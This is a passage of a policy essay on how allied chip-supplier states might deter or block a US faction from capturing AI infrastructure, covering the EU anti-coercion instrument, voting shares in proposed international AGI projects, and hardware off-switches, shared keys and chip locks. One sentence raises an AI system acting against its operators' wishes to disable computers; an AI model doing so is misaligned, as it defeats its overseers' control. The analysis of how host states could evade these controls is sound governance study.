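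The instrument requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single country can veto it. In principle, the others could restrict ASML's exports even if the Dutch voted against it, which answers one of the main objections to treating ASML as a European asset. But the procedure is slow, because the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and governments then have another eight to ten weeks to vote.

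EU ambassadors held an emergency meeting on 18 January. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, reported soon afterwards that the EU had not yet found a majority for its strongest measures, including the instrument. Hoyle's *A 'trade bazooka', tariffs and a World Cup boycott* quotes the economist Sander Tordoir, who thought the EU was unlikely to use the instrument because many governments feared a cycle of escalation. He thought a European boycott of the football World Cup was more likely.

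Experts who agreed the threat was serious disagreed about what to do. Bruegel wanted the EU to trigger the instrument at once, because even starting the procedure would show unity. ECFR's *Keep ice cool* (2026), from a European foreign policy think tank, advised leaders to put unity first and consider playing for time.

The Dutch were divided too. Prime Minister Dick Schoof wanted to settle the matter within NATO, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch PM Urges Diplomatic Efforts to Resolve US Tariff Threats* (2026). In a debate in the Dutch lower house, a member said that a majority had been preparing to demand a more assertive European line, and praised France and Germany for saying openly that the instrument might be used. But an analyst quoted by Edwards said that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was trying to soften the EU's response.

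Trump dropped the tariff threat on 21 January, four days after making it. Semafor's *Trump announces 'framework' on Greenland deal, drops tariff threats* (2026) reports that he claimed to have reached the "framework of a future deal" with NATO. Earlier that day, he had said he would not take Greenland by force. By then, the EU had not used the instrument or restricted ASML's exports.

Chatham House thinks the outcome shows that the instrument can deter, because markets and policymakers had come to believe that the EU might use it. That is possible, but a government that read OSW's report of the missing majority would have had good reason to doubt that the EU would act. Falling share prices are at least as good an explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that the tariff threat caused a mass sell-off on 20 January, the day before Trump reversed course. Investors may have feared the tariffs, European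 retaliation or both, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

European resistance and market losses seem to have made Trump postpone a demand that he could easily revive later. People in the middle of a takeover would find it much harder to back down, because they might go to prison if they failed. They would probably tolerate far larger stock market losses.

The instrument also has a legal limit that would matter more in a takeover than it did over Greenland. It applies only when another country uses economic pressure to interfere with the choices of the EU or its members. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues expect this condition to be met whenever the EU has reason to use the instrument. That seems right for a trade dispute. But if an American faction used AI against Americans without coercing the EU or its members, the instrument would not apply, and individual countries would have to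 rely on Article 9.

### Would allies recognise a takeover and pay to stop it?

A takeover of AI infrastructure might be much harder to identify than the threat over Greenland, when European governments knew exactly what Washington wanted and when the tariffs would start. Suppose a president cited a national emergency, perhaps a real one, and used the Defense Production Act to claim most of the cloud companies' capacity. Judges might disagree about whether to block the order, as they did over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A foreign minister who called this a takeover would be taking sides in an American constitutional dispute while it was still in court.

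Some acts would be clearer signs of a takeover, such as ignoring a Supreme Court ruling or cancelling an election, but by then the government might already have the computing power it needed. Davidson suggests that allies start asking now to see the written rules for how AI systems used by the US government should behave. If Washington agreed, the allies might notice if officials removed a rule, such as one against helping to break the law. A faction could still avoid disclosing its most important systems.

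Even if the allies recognised a takeover, they would need a reason to oppose it. Davidson offers a good one: they benefit from American democracy, since they can expect a democratic United States to be a more reliable ally and they want several American AI companies competing for their business. But these benefits are long-term and would go to every democracy, while a supplier that stopped its deliveries would lose money at once. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues propose spreading such losses across Europe, so that Siemens Energy, for example, would not bear €7 billion alone. The Asian suppliers would need a similar arrangement, though Taiwan could not insure itself against invasion.

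The coalition's aims may be a bigger problem than the losses it would have to bear. Dada and Davidson both want the suppliers to bargain for access to American AI. A faction that had seized the data centres could provide that access, and might offer better terms than an elected government in return for the suppliers' silence. Under a deal that exchanged chips for access, the suppliers would then have to keep sending chips. Dada treated the June directive as a threat to European access, which it was, but this concern is much narrower than how an American government uses AI at home.

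Allies would have a stronger motive if they expected to be the next victims. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes restricting ASML's exports as an appealing "desperation move" for countries that expect AI to leave them behind, even if the restrictions harm their own economies. A government that expected an American faction to dominate it within a few years might reason the same way, and would have less to lose from retaliation. The suppliers would probably reach that conclusion at different times. Denmark, which has been threatened over Greenland, might reach it years before Japan.

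The suppliers could settle some of these questions beforehand by agreeing which acts would make them stop deliveries. A short list of obvious triggers would save time in a crisis and might deter some of the acts on it, but it would miss a takeover that was technically legal. The governments would also have to plan for the collapse of American democracy while relying on American protection, and neither Dada nor Davidson asks them to make such plans.

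## How would an allied AI project divide votes and sites, and why would Washington join?

If Washington agreed to share control of advanced AI, the supplier states could have votes and data centres of their own instead of relying on threats to stop deliveries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for this, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. A group of democracies would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

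The project would have nine founding members. Five of them already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes": the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are supplier states: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most capable models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train these models.

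Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a bargain in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. The author describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. But the plan gives exact voting shares, so we can work out which decisions each member could pass or block.

### Who could pass or block a decision?

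Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Half of that 10% would be split equally and half by population. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy some of it, but without votes.

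Most decisions would need a simple majority. The other countries would together have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could make those decisions alone, and the others could not pass anything without it.

For major decisions, the main text of the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a decision. The Five Eyes countries would be one short, so Washington would need at least one supplier state. The four supplier states could block a decision by themselves, but only if all four opposed it. If South Korea sided with Washington, for example, the other three would need another founder, such as Canada, to join them.

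This test gives small countries more power than their equity does. The eight smaller founders would hold just under 1.9% each on average, and a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. If richer founders invested more, New Zealand's share might fall too low for a seat, but its agreement would still count as much as Germany's.

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight in a rough draft, but it would remove the allies' veto. If countries bought all the equity for sale, so that every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and it could get them from countries that weren't founders. China is among the countries that would be invited to buy equity. If it bought 15%, Washington and Beijing could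 together pass a major decision that all eight other founders opposed.

The United States might not need even one partner. The table shows how its share of the votes would depend on who owns the 23%, assuming non-voting shares are not counted.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | Equity that carries a vote | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countries hold all of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
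| Companies hold half of it | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for this to happen. But if unsold shares carried no vote, the United States would have the same 67.5% on the project's first day, before anyone had bought equity.

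This result depends on counting only voting equity. If the treaty required two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity, the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. The main text bases votes on equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. If those shares carried no votes, companies would have to buy only 12 percentage points for the United States to reach two-thirds of the votes.

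None of this would let Washington make a major decision alone, because the founders' test would still require the support of five other founders, however the equity was sold. That requirement is worth far more to the allies than their 15%.

### What would count as a major decision?

The main text gives three examples of major decisions: setting the fundamental rules for how the AI should behave, releasing model weights and deploying models. The draft treaty's list is longer:

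- which company develops the AI
- limits on the rules for the AI's behaviour
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to give a private company the rights to the project's technology
- whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

The vote on the AI's behaviour could be a valuable check. One proposed rule would prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Under the main text's voting system, an American faction that wanted a loyal AI would have to persuade five allied governments to drop this rule, or break the treaty.

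The vote on enforcement would be much less useful against the United States. The draft includes a commitment not to use the project's AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home, which covers much of what allies would fear from capture. But enforcing it would take two-thirds of the votes. With 52%, the United States could block any action against itself, because the draft doesn't suspend a member's vote when its own conduct is in question.

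Without the founders' test, Washington might also be able to use the enforcement powers against other countries. A country that lost its good standing would lose access to the project's AI and to all AI-related trade. A US government with 67.5% of the votes could threaten any non-member with that loss.

Everything not on the list would need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The table applies this to the four ways a government might take control of AI infrastructure in its territory.

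| Route to capture | Major decisions that might get in the way | What Washington could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Denying service to others | When to deploy a model | Order an American contractor to cut off foreigners after deployment |
| Compelling a firm to work for the state | Which company develops the AI | Give that company orders under American law |
| Taking over management | Which company develops the AI | Replace the company's managers and leave the contract in place |
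| Using the systems in secret | When to deploy a model, and the rules for its behaviour | Choose the project's staff and divide up its computing time |

The first three gaps exist because the contractors the author suggests are all American-owned. An order under the Defense Production Act would go to the company, and the project's board would have no vote on it. Allies could take the contract away from a company that obeyed, but that would be a major decision, which the United States could block.

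The draft's largest gap is secret use. A developer can use a model internally before deploying it to anyone else, and the draft doesn't say who may do so or for what purpose. The United States could, by simple majority, give its own intelligence agencies computing time and decide which allied officials saw the records. The allies could close much of this gap by insisting that internal use for any government counts as deployment, but Washington would then lose some of the day-to-day control that is supposed to make the plan attractive.

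### Where would the data centres be?

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The draft doesn't say how to divide the second half. If the eight other founders shared it equally, each would host about 6%. If it all went to neighbouring Canada, where electricity is cheap, Washington would have only one government to pressure.

If an American government seized the project's sites on its soil, it would get half of the project's chips. But it would also have the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and the other cloud companies, which would stay outside the project.

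The draft treaty would limit members' use of those other data centres, but only for training new models. A member would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. At a typical 400 trillion useful operations a second for each H100, 1% of the American stock, or roughly 120,000 chips, would reach that limit in about eight months. With 10%, it would take less than a month. Inspectors would therefore have to check individual data centres to detect a secret training run, since they could learn very little from the national total.

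The limit also doesn't cover running a model that already exists. A faction with a usable copy of the project's AI could run it on the cloud companies' chips without using the project's own sites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, which would make such a copy harder to get, and giving the leaders of every founding state access to off-switches for the data centres. It concedes that the United States might not accept the off-switches.

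The proposal excludes Taiwan from the founders to improve the chances that China will join, though Taiwan could buy equity under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. The test for founders would therefore exclude the government with the best legal means of restraining the United States.

### What would Washington gain by joining?

The author thinks the plan could start with campaigning inside the United States. Other democracies would form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as Dada and Davidson also propose. Together they would offer it money, skilled people, secure supplies of chips, and protection against one person or institution gaining too much power.

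#### Money

The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If countries in good standing got their 10% free, the United States would pay about $578 billion of a $1 trillion project, the other founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion.

Sharing costs with allies would save the US government a large sum only if it had planned to pay for everything itself. American companies are already building AI infrastructure, mostly with private money, so joining would mean asking Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars in new spending. Cost-sharing would appeal more to Washington if investors stopped funding the companies.

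#### A monopoly

Members would agree to stop training their own frontier models, which would give the American-led project a clearer lead. The author values this lead because it would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. But the other founders have little to give up, since the companies closest to building AGI are mostly American. A promise from China would matter much more, but China would be free to stay out.

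#### Chips

Secure supplies would be the best incentive for Washington to join. The United States would be first in line for the most advanced chips, and ASML and TSMC would expand production because governments had guaranteed demand. Members would also try to persuade other suppliers not to sell to countries outside the agreement.

Washington has been pursuing similar aims through Pax Silica without offering its partners a vote on American AI. The initiative has grown quickly since December 2025. The European Union began as a guest, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, but by June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member. European and Asian suppliers therefore now share a forum, although Washington leads it.

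On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that nine partners had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. They included four of the eight countries proposed as co-founders: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions" and unfair trade practices.

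If Japan or South Korea later threatened to withhold supplies from the United States, Washington could use that wording to accuse it of the coercion the declaration opposes. The declaration wouldn't physically prevent a cut-off, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. Even so, if Washington can get promises like these without giving anything up, it has less reason to give allies votes in exchange for firmer ones.

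In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to expand researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Giving scientists time on computers is a much smaller concession than giving foreign governments a vote on how the leading AI models behave. On regulation, American policy has moved away from joint control. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries committed in June to favouring pro-growth policies over strict rules for AI.

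#### Limits on power

The paper also lists "additional institutional checks and balances" as a benefit to the United States. Many members of Congress might agree, especially those who fear what a future president could do with AGI. But a president planning to misuse AI would see those checks as a reason not to join.

The Trump administration has preferred checks that the companies run themselves. The accord six of them signed in September has no legally enforceable requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says the companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want the independent committee that will oversee this work to meet by 31 January 2027. None of these arrangements gives an allied government a role.

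A treaty with allies might appeal to a different administration if the president expected to lose the next election and wanted to limit what a successor could do. An ordinary statute could also limit a successor to some extent, but a later Congress could repeal it without offending eight other governments.

### Would threats work better?

The author also lists threats that other countries could make. Supplier states could refuse to sell the United States processors or EUV machines, or offer them to China instead. Allied governments could close their markets to American AI or ban their citizens from working on it. They could buy as many chips as possible and use them only in an international project. The most extreme threats listed are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

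The threat to withhold chips depends heavily on Taiwan, which would not be a founding member. A military threat from Canada or the Netherlands would not be credible in conditions at all like today's.

Allied states could put pressure on Washington by banning their citizens from American AI projects, because the United States relies on foreign researchers. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or now work in, a country other than the United States and China. But that figure includes foreigners who have built their careers in America. Democracies would struggle to order them home, and many could apply for American citizenship.

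The author accepts that many of these threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but gives two reasons why they might still work. First, if governments came to think AGI was close, countries without it might fear losing all their power and take risks that now seem absurd. Second, the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so give up little by joining.

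The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants the project to act as a check on Washington. Washington might accept a version that leaves the United States in charge of nearly everything, but that version would do little to restrain it. Off-switches, a founders' veto and a vote on internal use would restrain it more, but Washington would then need a much stronger reason to join. The founders' test seems the best compromise, because it leaves daily management alone and applies to only a few decisions.

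The author describes two situations in which Washington might consider the deal. In the first, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and the main attraction is sharing costs. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that years of progress happen in months. The author thinks the first situation is more likely, but that the second would give an international project a better chance, because the United States would accept larger costs and allied threats would be more credible.

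American policy in 2026 gives reason to doubt the last step. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump has announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". He has noted that many people expect AI to change the world more than the industrial revolution did, and concluded that the United States should stay ahead, which is the stated purpose of the Super Intelligence Force. Officials who expect AI to bring enormous power may be less willing to share it, even if their allies are more desperate.

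Fear of a catastrophe might give Washington a better reason to share control than the expectation of power. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows how reluctant Trump was to cooperate in early October. By mid-November, however, American and Chinese officials were preparing to discuss how to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA. That is far from joint control, but it suggests that Washington will talk even to a rival when it fears an accident. A serious incident might make Washington more open to an allied project.

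The author has become less confident. The newsletter version adds that AI may speed up its own development less than the author had thought, and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make AI safe. Either possibility would weaken the case for putting the whole field under one project.

### Would Belfield's partnership restrain Washington?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an allied project that would require less of the United States. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Washington leads and allies contribute money and parts in return for access. Its members would include Taiwan and the other supplier states, along with companies such as Nvidia, ASML and TSMC.

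Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding. He expects Washington to reject all three because they could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. The US government would instead make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw. American security agencies would guard the computing clusters, which would all be in the United States.

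A US government could therefore seize every chip the partnership used for training. If allies withdrew in protest, they would stop contributing money and new chips, but the existing clusters would keep running. Forethought's plan would leave half of the project's chips abroad, so its division of sites offers more protection.

Belfield nonetheless ranks an allied project as less prone to misuse than a purely national one, partly because it would be harder to keep secret. Partners would have to know when a major training run would start, how long it would last, how much computing power it needed and what data it used. Parliaments in several countries would also debate the cost. Allies might notice preparations for a new and more dangerous model, which they could easily miss if Washington worked alone, but they would be much less likely to notice officials misusing a model that already existed.

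The partnership might also give allies copies of finished models. In one version, licensed companies or public agencies in each country would receive the weights and offer access to local users. Washington could still stop future models from reaching Europe, but a German operator could keep running the copy it had. Germany could also seize that copy for its own purposes. Belfield suggests international monitoring to prevent operators from copying the weights or retraining the model to do dangerous things.

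Belfield's plan and Forethought's would both make a takeover simpler in one respect. Belfield acknowledges that the number of frontier projects might fall from perhaps four to one. At present, a faction that controls one AI company still faces competitors with similar models and staff who might refuse to help it. With a single project, the faction would need to capture only one organisation, and no American competitor would have an equally capable model.

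### What if the allies built their own?

The Oxford plan, by Abecassis and colleagues, would exclude both the United States and China. It is aimed at "bridge powers", countries with useful researchers, data and computers but not enough to compete alone. A few of these countries would host the main facilities, because researchers work better when many of them are in one place and large computing clusters are more efficient than scattered ones.

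Member governments would supervise appointed managers, who would have enough freedom to act quickly. The plan has no fixed voting formula, and the founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, so we can't say how many governments could stop an abuse. A country that hosted a main facility could also have far more practical control than its vote gave it. If France hosted the largest cluster, French police could take it over, just as American police could with one in Virginia.

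Washington could not send police to any of the project's sites, but it could use the foreign direct product rule to block chip sales to the project. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that getting enough computing power requires, in practice, American-produced processors, and that their infrastructure plans assume continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Chips already installed would keep working, so the project would be most vulnerable in its first years, while it was still buying them.

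The plan would also start from a small base. The EU intends to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips. If each chip matched an H100, the total would be about 4% of the computing power now in the United States. Newer chips are more powerful, but the American total is also growing fast.

Abecassis and colleagues think the project could stay competitive by choosing its research carefully and using computers more efficiently. They project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, but warn that such figures are unreliable. Leicht's figure of $500 billion is much higher, partly because it covers a whole company, including years of salaries, experiments and customer service, while theirs covers only the hardware for one cluster.

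A bridge-power project would not directly stop a US government from misusing AI against Americans. It would protect its members if Washington cut them off, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, because they would have their own models. It would also leave at least one capable developer outside the control of an American faction.

The project might also be useful in negotiations. The Forethought paper lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that could bring Washington into a joint project, and Belfield thinks a credible alternative would help allies get better terms. He calls such an alternative a second-best option, partly because its East Asian members would struggle to replace American military protection. The members would also have to buy several years' worth of American chips before the alternative became credible, and Washington could restrict sales once it understood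 what the chips were for.

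## Could keys and off-switches held in several countries stop a takeover?

Votes on a governing board would do little to restrain a government willing to break the treaty that set up the board. If American officials took over a project's data centres in Virginia, they could run whatever they wanted on the chips there, regardless of how Japan or the Netherlands had voted. Several proposals would therefore build the vote into the machines, so that chips would stop working, or a model would stay unreadable, unless enough governments supplied a cryptographic key (a long secret number) or a signature made with one.

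### How can five countries share one secret?

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose five countries want to lock something with the number 12, so that any three of them can open it. They choose a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 12, such as *y* = 12 + 5*x* + 2*x*², and give each country one point on it. The first country gets the value of *y* at *x* = 1, which is 19. The others get 30, 45, 64 and 87.

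Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three countries can work out where it crosses the axis. The first three would calculate 3 × 19 − 3 × 30 + 45 = 12. Two countries can't do this, because for every possible secret there is a curve that fits both their points. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number. With ordinary whole numbers, the first two countries could at least tell that the secret was even.)

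The method works for any *threshold approval* rule, under which an action needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* parties. If five countries hold shares and any three can recover the secret, they can still recover it when one country loses its share or stays silent, but not when three stay silent.

A serious limitation of sharing a secret is that once three countries have put the number together, whoever did the calculation can keep a copy, and the others can't take it back.

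Digital signatures avoid this. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without being able to forge one. Five countries can each sign with their own key, or they can split one key so that any three can sign together without assembling it. A signature can also cover only one job or one week, after which the permission expires.

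### Chips that run only signed jobs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest dividing control of the "start switch" for the riskiest AI jobs. A chip would begin such a job only after all the chosen parties had signed it. The signers could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. In an allied version, each supplier state would have a key. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

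The job would stop if any one signer did not sign. That would obstruct an American government that had compelled a cloud company to work for it or replaced the company's managers, because the lock works the same way whoever runs the data centre. But the United States would presumably be a signer too, and could refuse to sign jobs in Germany. The lock would therefore make it easier for one country to deny service to others.

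Sastry and colleagues warn that the scheme could give every veto holder great power, and that vetoes often block useful changes as well as harmful ones. They call the scheme speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

Signers would also need to know what they were approving. An agency could describe a surveillance job as fraud detection, and companies and armed forces would be reluctant to reveal the details of their jobs. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into "zero-knowledge proofs", which let someone prove a claim about a job without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a training run was below an agreed size, but it could not show why an agency wanted the results.

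### Weekly signatures for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a blunter design in January 2025. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, industrial AI hardware would include a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

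The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not keep one data centre running without allowing all the others to run. If they withheld a signature, AI hardware everywhere would stop within about a week.

This limits the signers' power, since a group of governments could not switch off a rival's data centres and keep their own running. But it makes the design a poor defence against capture by one government, because stopping the data centres in Virginia would mean stopping those in Frankfurt and Tokyo too. The signers would probably accept that only if they expected a catastrophe.

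The design would still stop chips that are already installed, which a chip embargo can't do. Without the signatures, the chips would stop working within days, so the host state could no longer use them to monitor its own citizens.

According to Coinlive, a critic replied that a pause on this scale was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI.

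### Rules built into the hardware

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research, proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would check every job against a set of rules and permanently disable the device if someone tampered with it. The rules could, for example, limit the size of a training run or make model weights usable only on other devices of the same kind.

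*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how several governments could control the rules together. Manufacturers would build the public keys of major states or groups of states, called "approvers", into each device. Every approver would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the devices would lock if no new version replaced it.

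One approver could then shut down the whole system by not signing, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. A single holdout could still block new rules without stopping the chips. But if an extension needed too few signatures, a small group could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones in force at some of its own data centres.

Of the four designs, only built-in rules could stop misuse that nobody has noticed. If the rules limited training, a faction could not secretly train a much larger model on the locked chips.

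But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip often can't identify malicious use, because the harm depends on what someone does with the results. Combining people's movements and web browsing into profiles might involve the same computation whether the aim was to sell shoes or to find dissidents.

Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility that AI systems could do most of a country's military work, in which case whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. Rules enforced by hardware might then help keep the armed forces under the control of elected civilians. They consider it an open question whether anyone could turn military commitments into rules that a chip can check.

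Aarne and Petrie worry most about one state secretly freeing its own chips from the rules. That state could then refuse to sign any changes and become the only country not bound by the rules. They think this possibility alone might make the system unacceptable to important governments. The United States would have the most to gain from this because it hosts the most chips.

### Model weights in nine pieces

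Forethought's plan for a nine-country AI project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a piece. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could read the weights, so three could not block access by staying silent, but four could.

The United States could not block the unlocking on its own. Half of the project's computing power would be abroad, so the other founders could keep running the model if Washington tried to cut them off. A similar arrangement would have helped allies in June 2026, when Anthropic had the only working copies of Fable 5 and had to obey an American order.

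The split weights and the off-switches for the project's data centres are both meant to guard against the United States taking full control once the project has built AGI. The plan doesn't specify whether the leader of one founding country could use an off-switch alone. If so, any of nine governments could shut down the project during an unrelated quarrel. If several had to agree, the host state might have time to secure the data centres before the others could shut them down.

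The plan includes split weights only "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty mentions neither safeguard.

The table compares how the four designs would affect each route to capture. Compelling an operator and replacing its managers share a column because the locks would work the same way against both.

| Design | Host cuts off other users | Host compels the operator or replaces its managers | Host uses the systems in secret |
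|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that every party must sign | Gives the host another way to do it | Blocks unsigned jobs | Blocks them if signers understand the requests |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | No protection | Can stop the chips, but only in every country at once | The same, if the signers find out |
| Rules built into the hardware | Little protection | Blocks whatever the rules forbid | Blocks whatever the rules forbid |
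| Forethought's split weights | Six other founders can run the model elsewhere | Keeps a locked copy locked | No protection once the model is running |

### Does it matter who has the building?

The main objection to all these designs is that the host state would still have the buildings, the staff and the chips. A model's weights also have to be readable somewhere before it can answer a question, so once six founders had unlocked them for everyday use, the American data centres would hold a working copy. The pieces in nine capitals would then protect only the stored copies. A faction would therefore have a strong reason to wait until the model was running before it acted.

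A simple off-switch is also unreliable because the host state physically holds the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and find off-switches in four. They point out that if countries gather their chips in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But in a takeover, the host state's police could guard that point. Foreign inspectors could report that officials had locked them out, but couldn't turn off the power.

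A remote command has a similar weakness. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. His switch therefore depends on permission that runs out. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the chip stops when none is left. Each licence must also match a new random number from the chip, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

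If the chips' permission to run expired regularly, the host state could not keep them running just by cutting the network cable. Expiring permission could also help protect the weights. If the weights were readable only inside locked chips that needed new signatures every week, a seized data centre would soon stop being useful. The protection would then depend on how long the locks held while the chips were in the hands of the government they were meant to restrain.

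Petrie would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each controlling a simple but essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. His main concern is a well-funded private group working in secret, and he treats a state openly trying to unlock chips it holds as a harder test. Scher and Thiergart warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that chips at the time might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

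A US government attempting capture could also order American chip designers to help, so allies would want to check the locks before any chips were delivered. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, made by rival groups of countries, and having the device lock unless both give the same result. They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices.

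The locks might not have to last forever, because a government that couldn't unlock its chips would need to make new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie think that delay would give other countries a chance to react. Locks would also make the supplier states' chokepoints matter much sooner, because the American government could lose the compute it already has and its new deliveries at once.

The best argument for shared keys seems to be that they need to last only until the lack of new chips becomes a serious problem. That could still mean withstanding a determined state for many months.

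### What could go wrong with an off-switch?

An off-switch could stop computers by accident. Faulty security circuits or a broken connection between a data centre and the people who issue its licences might block legitimate work. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or send the data by satellite.

Longer licences prevent more accidental outages but give a government attempting a takeover more time. If licences lasted 90 days, officials who acted just after a renewal would have almost three months of normal service. With weekly licences they would have at most seven days, but hospitals and banks that relied on the same chips would be more exposed to an ordinary technical failure.

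Thieves might also target the keys. With a stolen key, they could issue unlimited licences, and if they destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate. Dividing the keys among countries would therefore make them harder to steal, as well as harder for one government to abuse.

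Nvidia opposes the whole idea, arguing that off-switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. The company has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might not buy chips that Washington could turn off. But Sastry and colleagues, who take the idea seriously, also warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use the mechanism to disable computers. A scheme limited to large AI data centres would avoid many of Nvidia's examples, though hospitals also use services that run in those data centres.

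The countries with keys might misuse them too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that groups of states could each have the power to disable much of the others' AI hardware. They don't expect states to use this power regularly, but think it would help countries that had fallen behind negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. But countries could also use it in a dispute over tariffs or fishing rights.

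Each renewal in Petrie's design would send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip. He expects this to raise concerns about leaks, especially at data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks. The Pentagon would probably demand an exemption for its classified systems, the ones an American faction would be most likely to misuse in secret.

### Would off-switches make a bargain binding?

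Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought proposes off-switches to protect the deal in which allies supply chips in return for access to American AI. The allies would supply the chips before they got that access. If the chips helped to produce superintelligence, the United States might become powerful enough to dominate without its allies, and it could then break its promise with little to lose.

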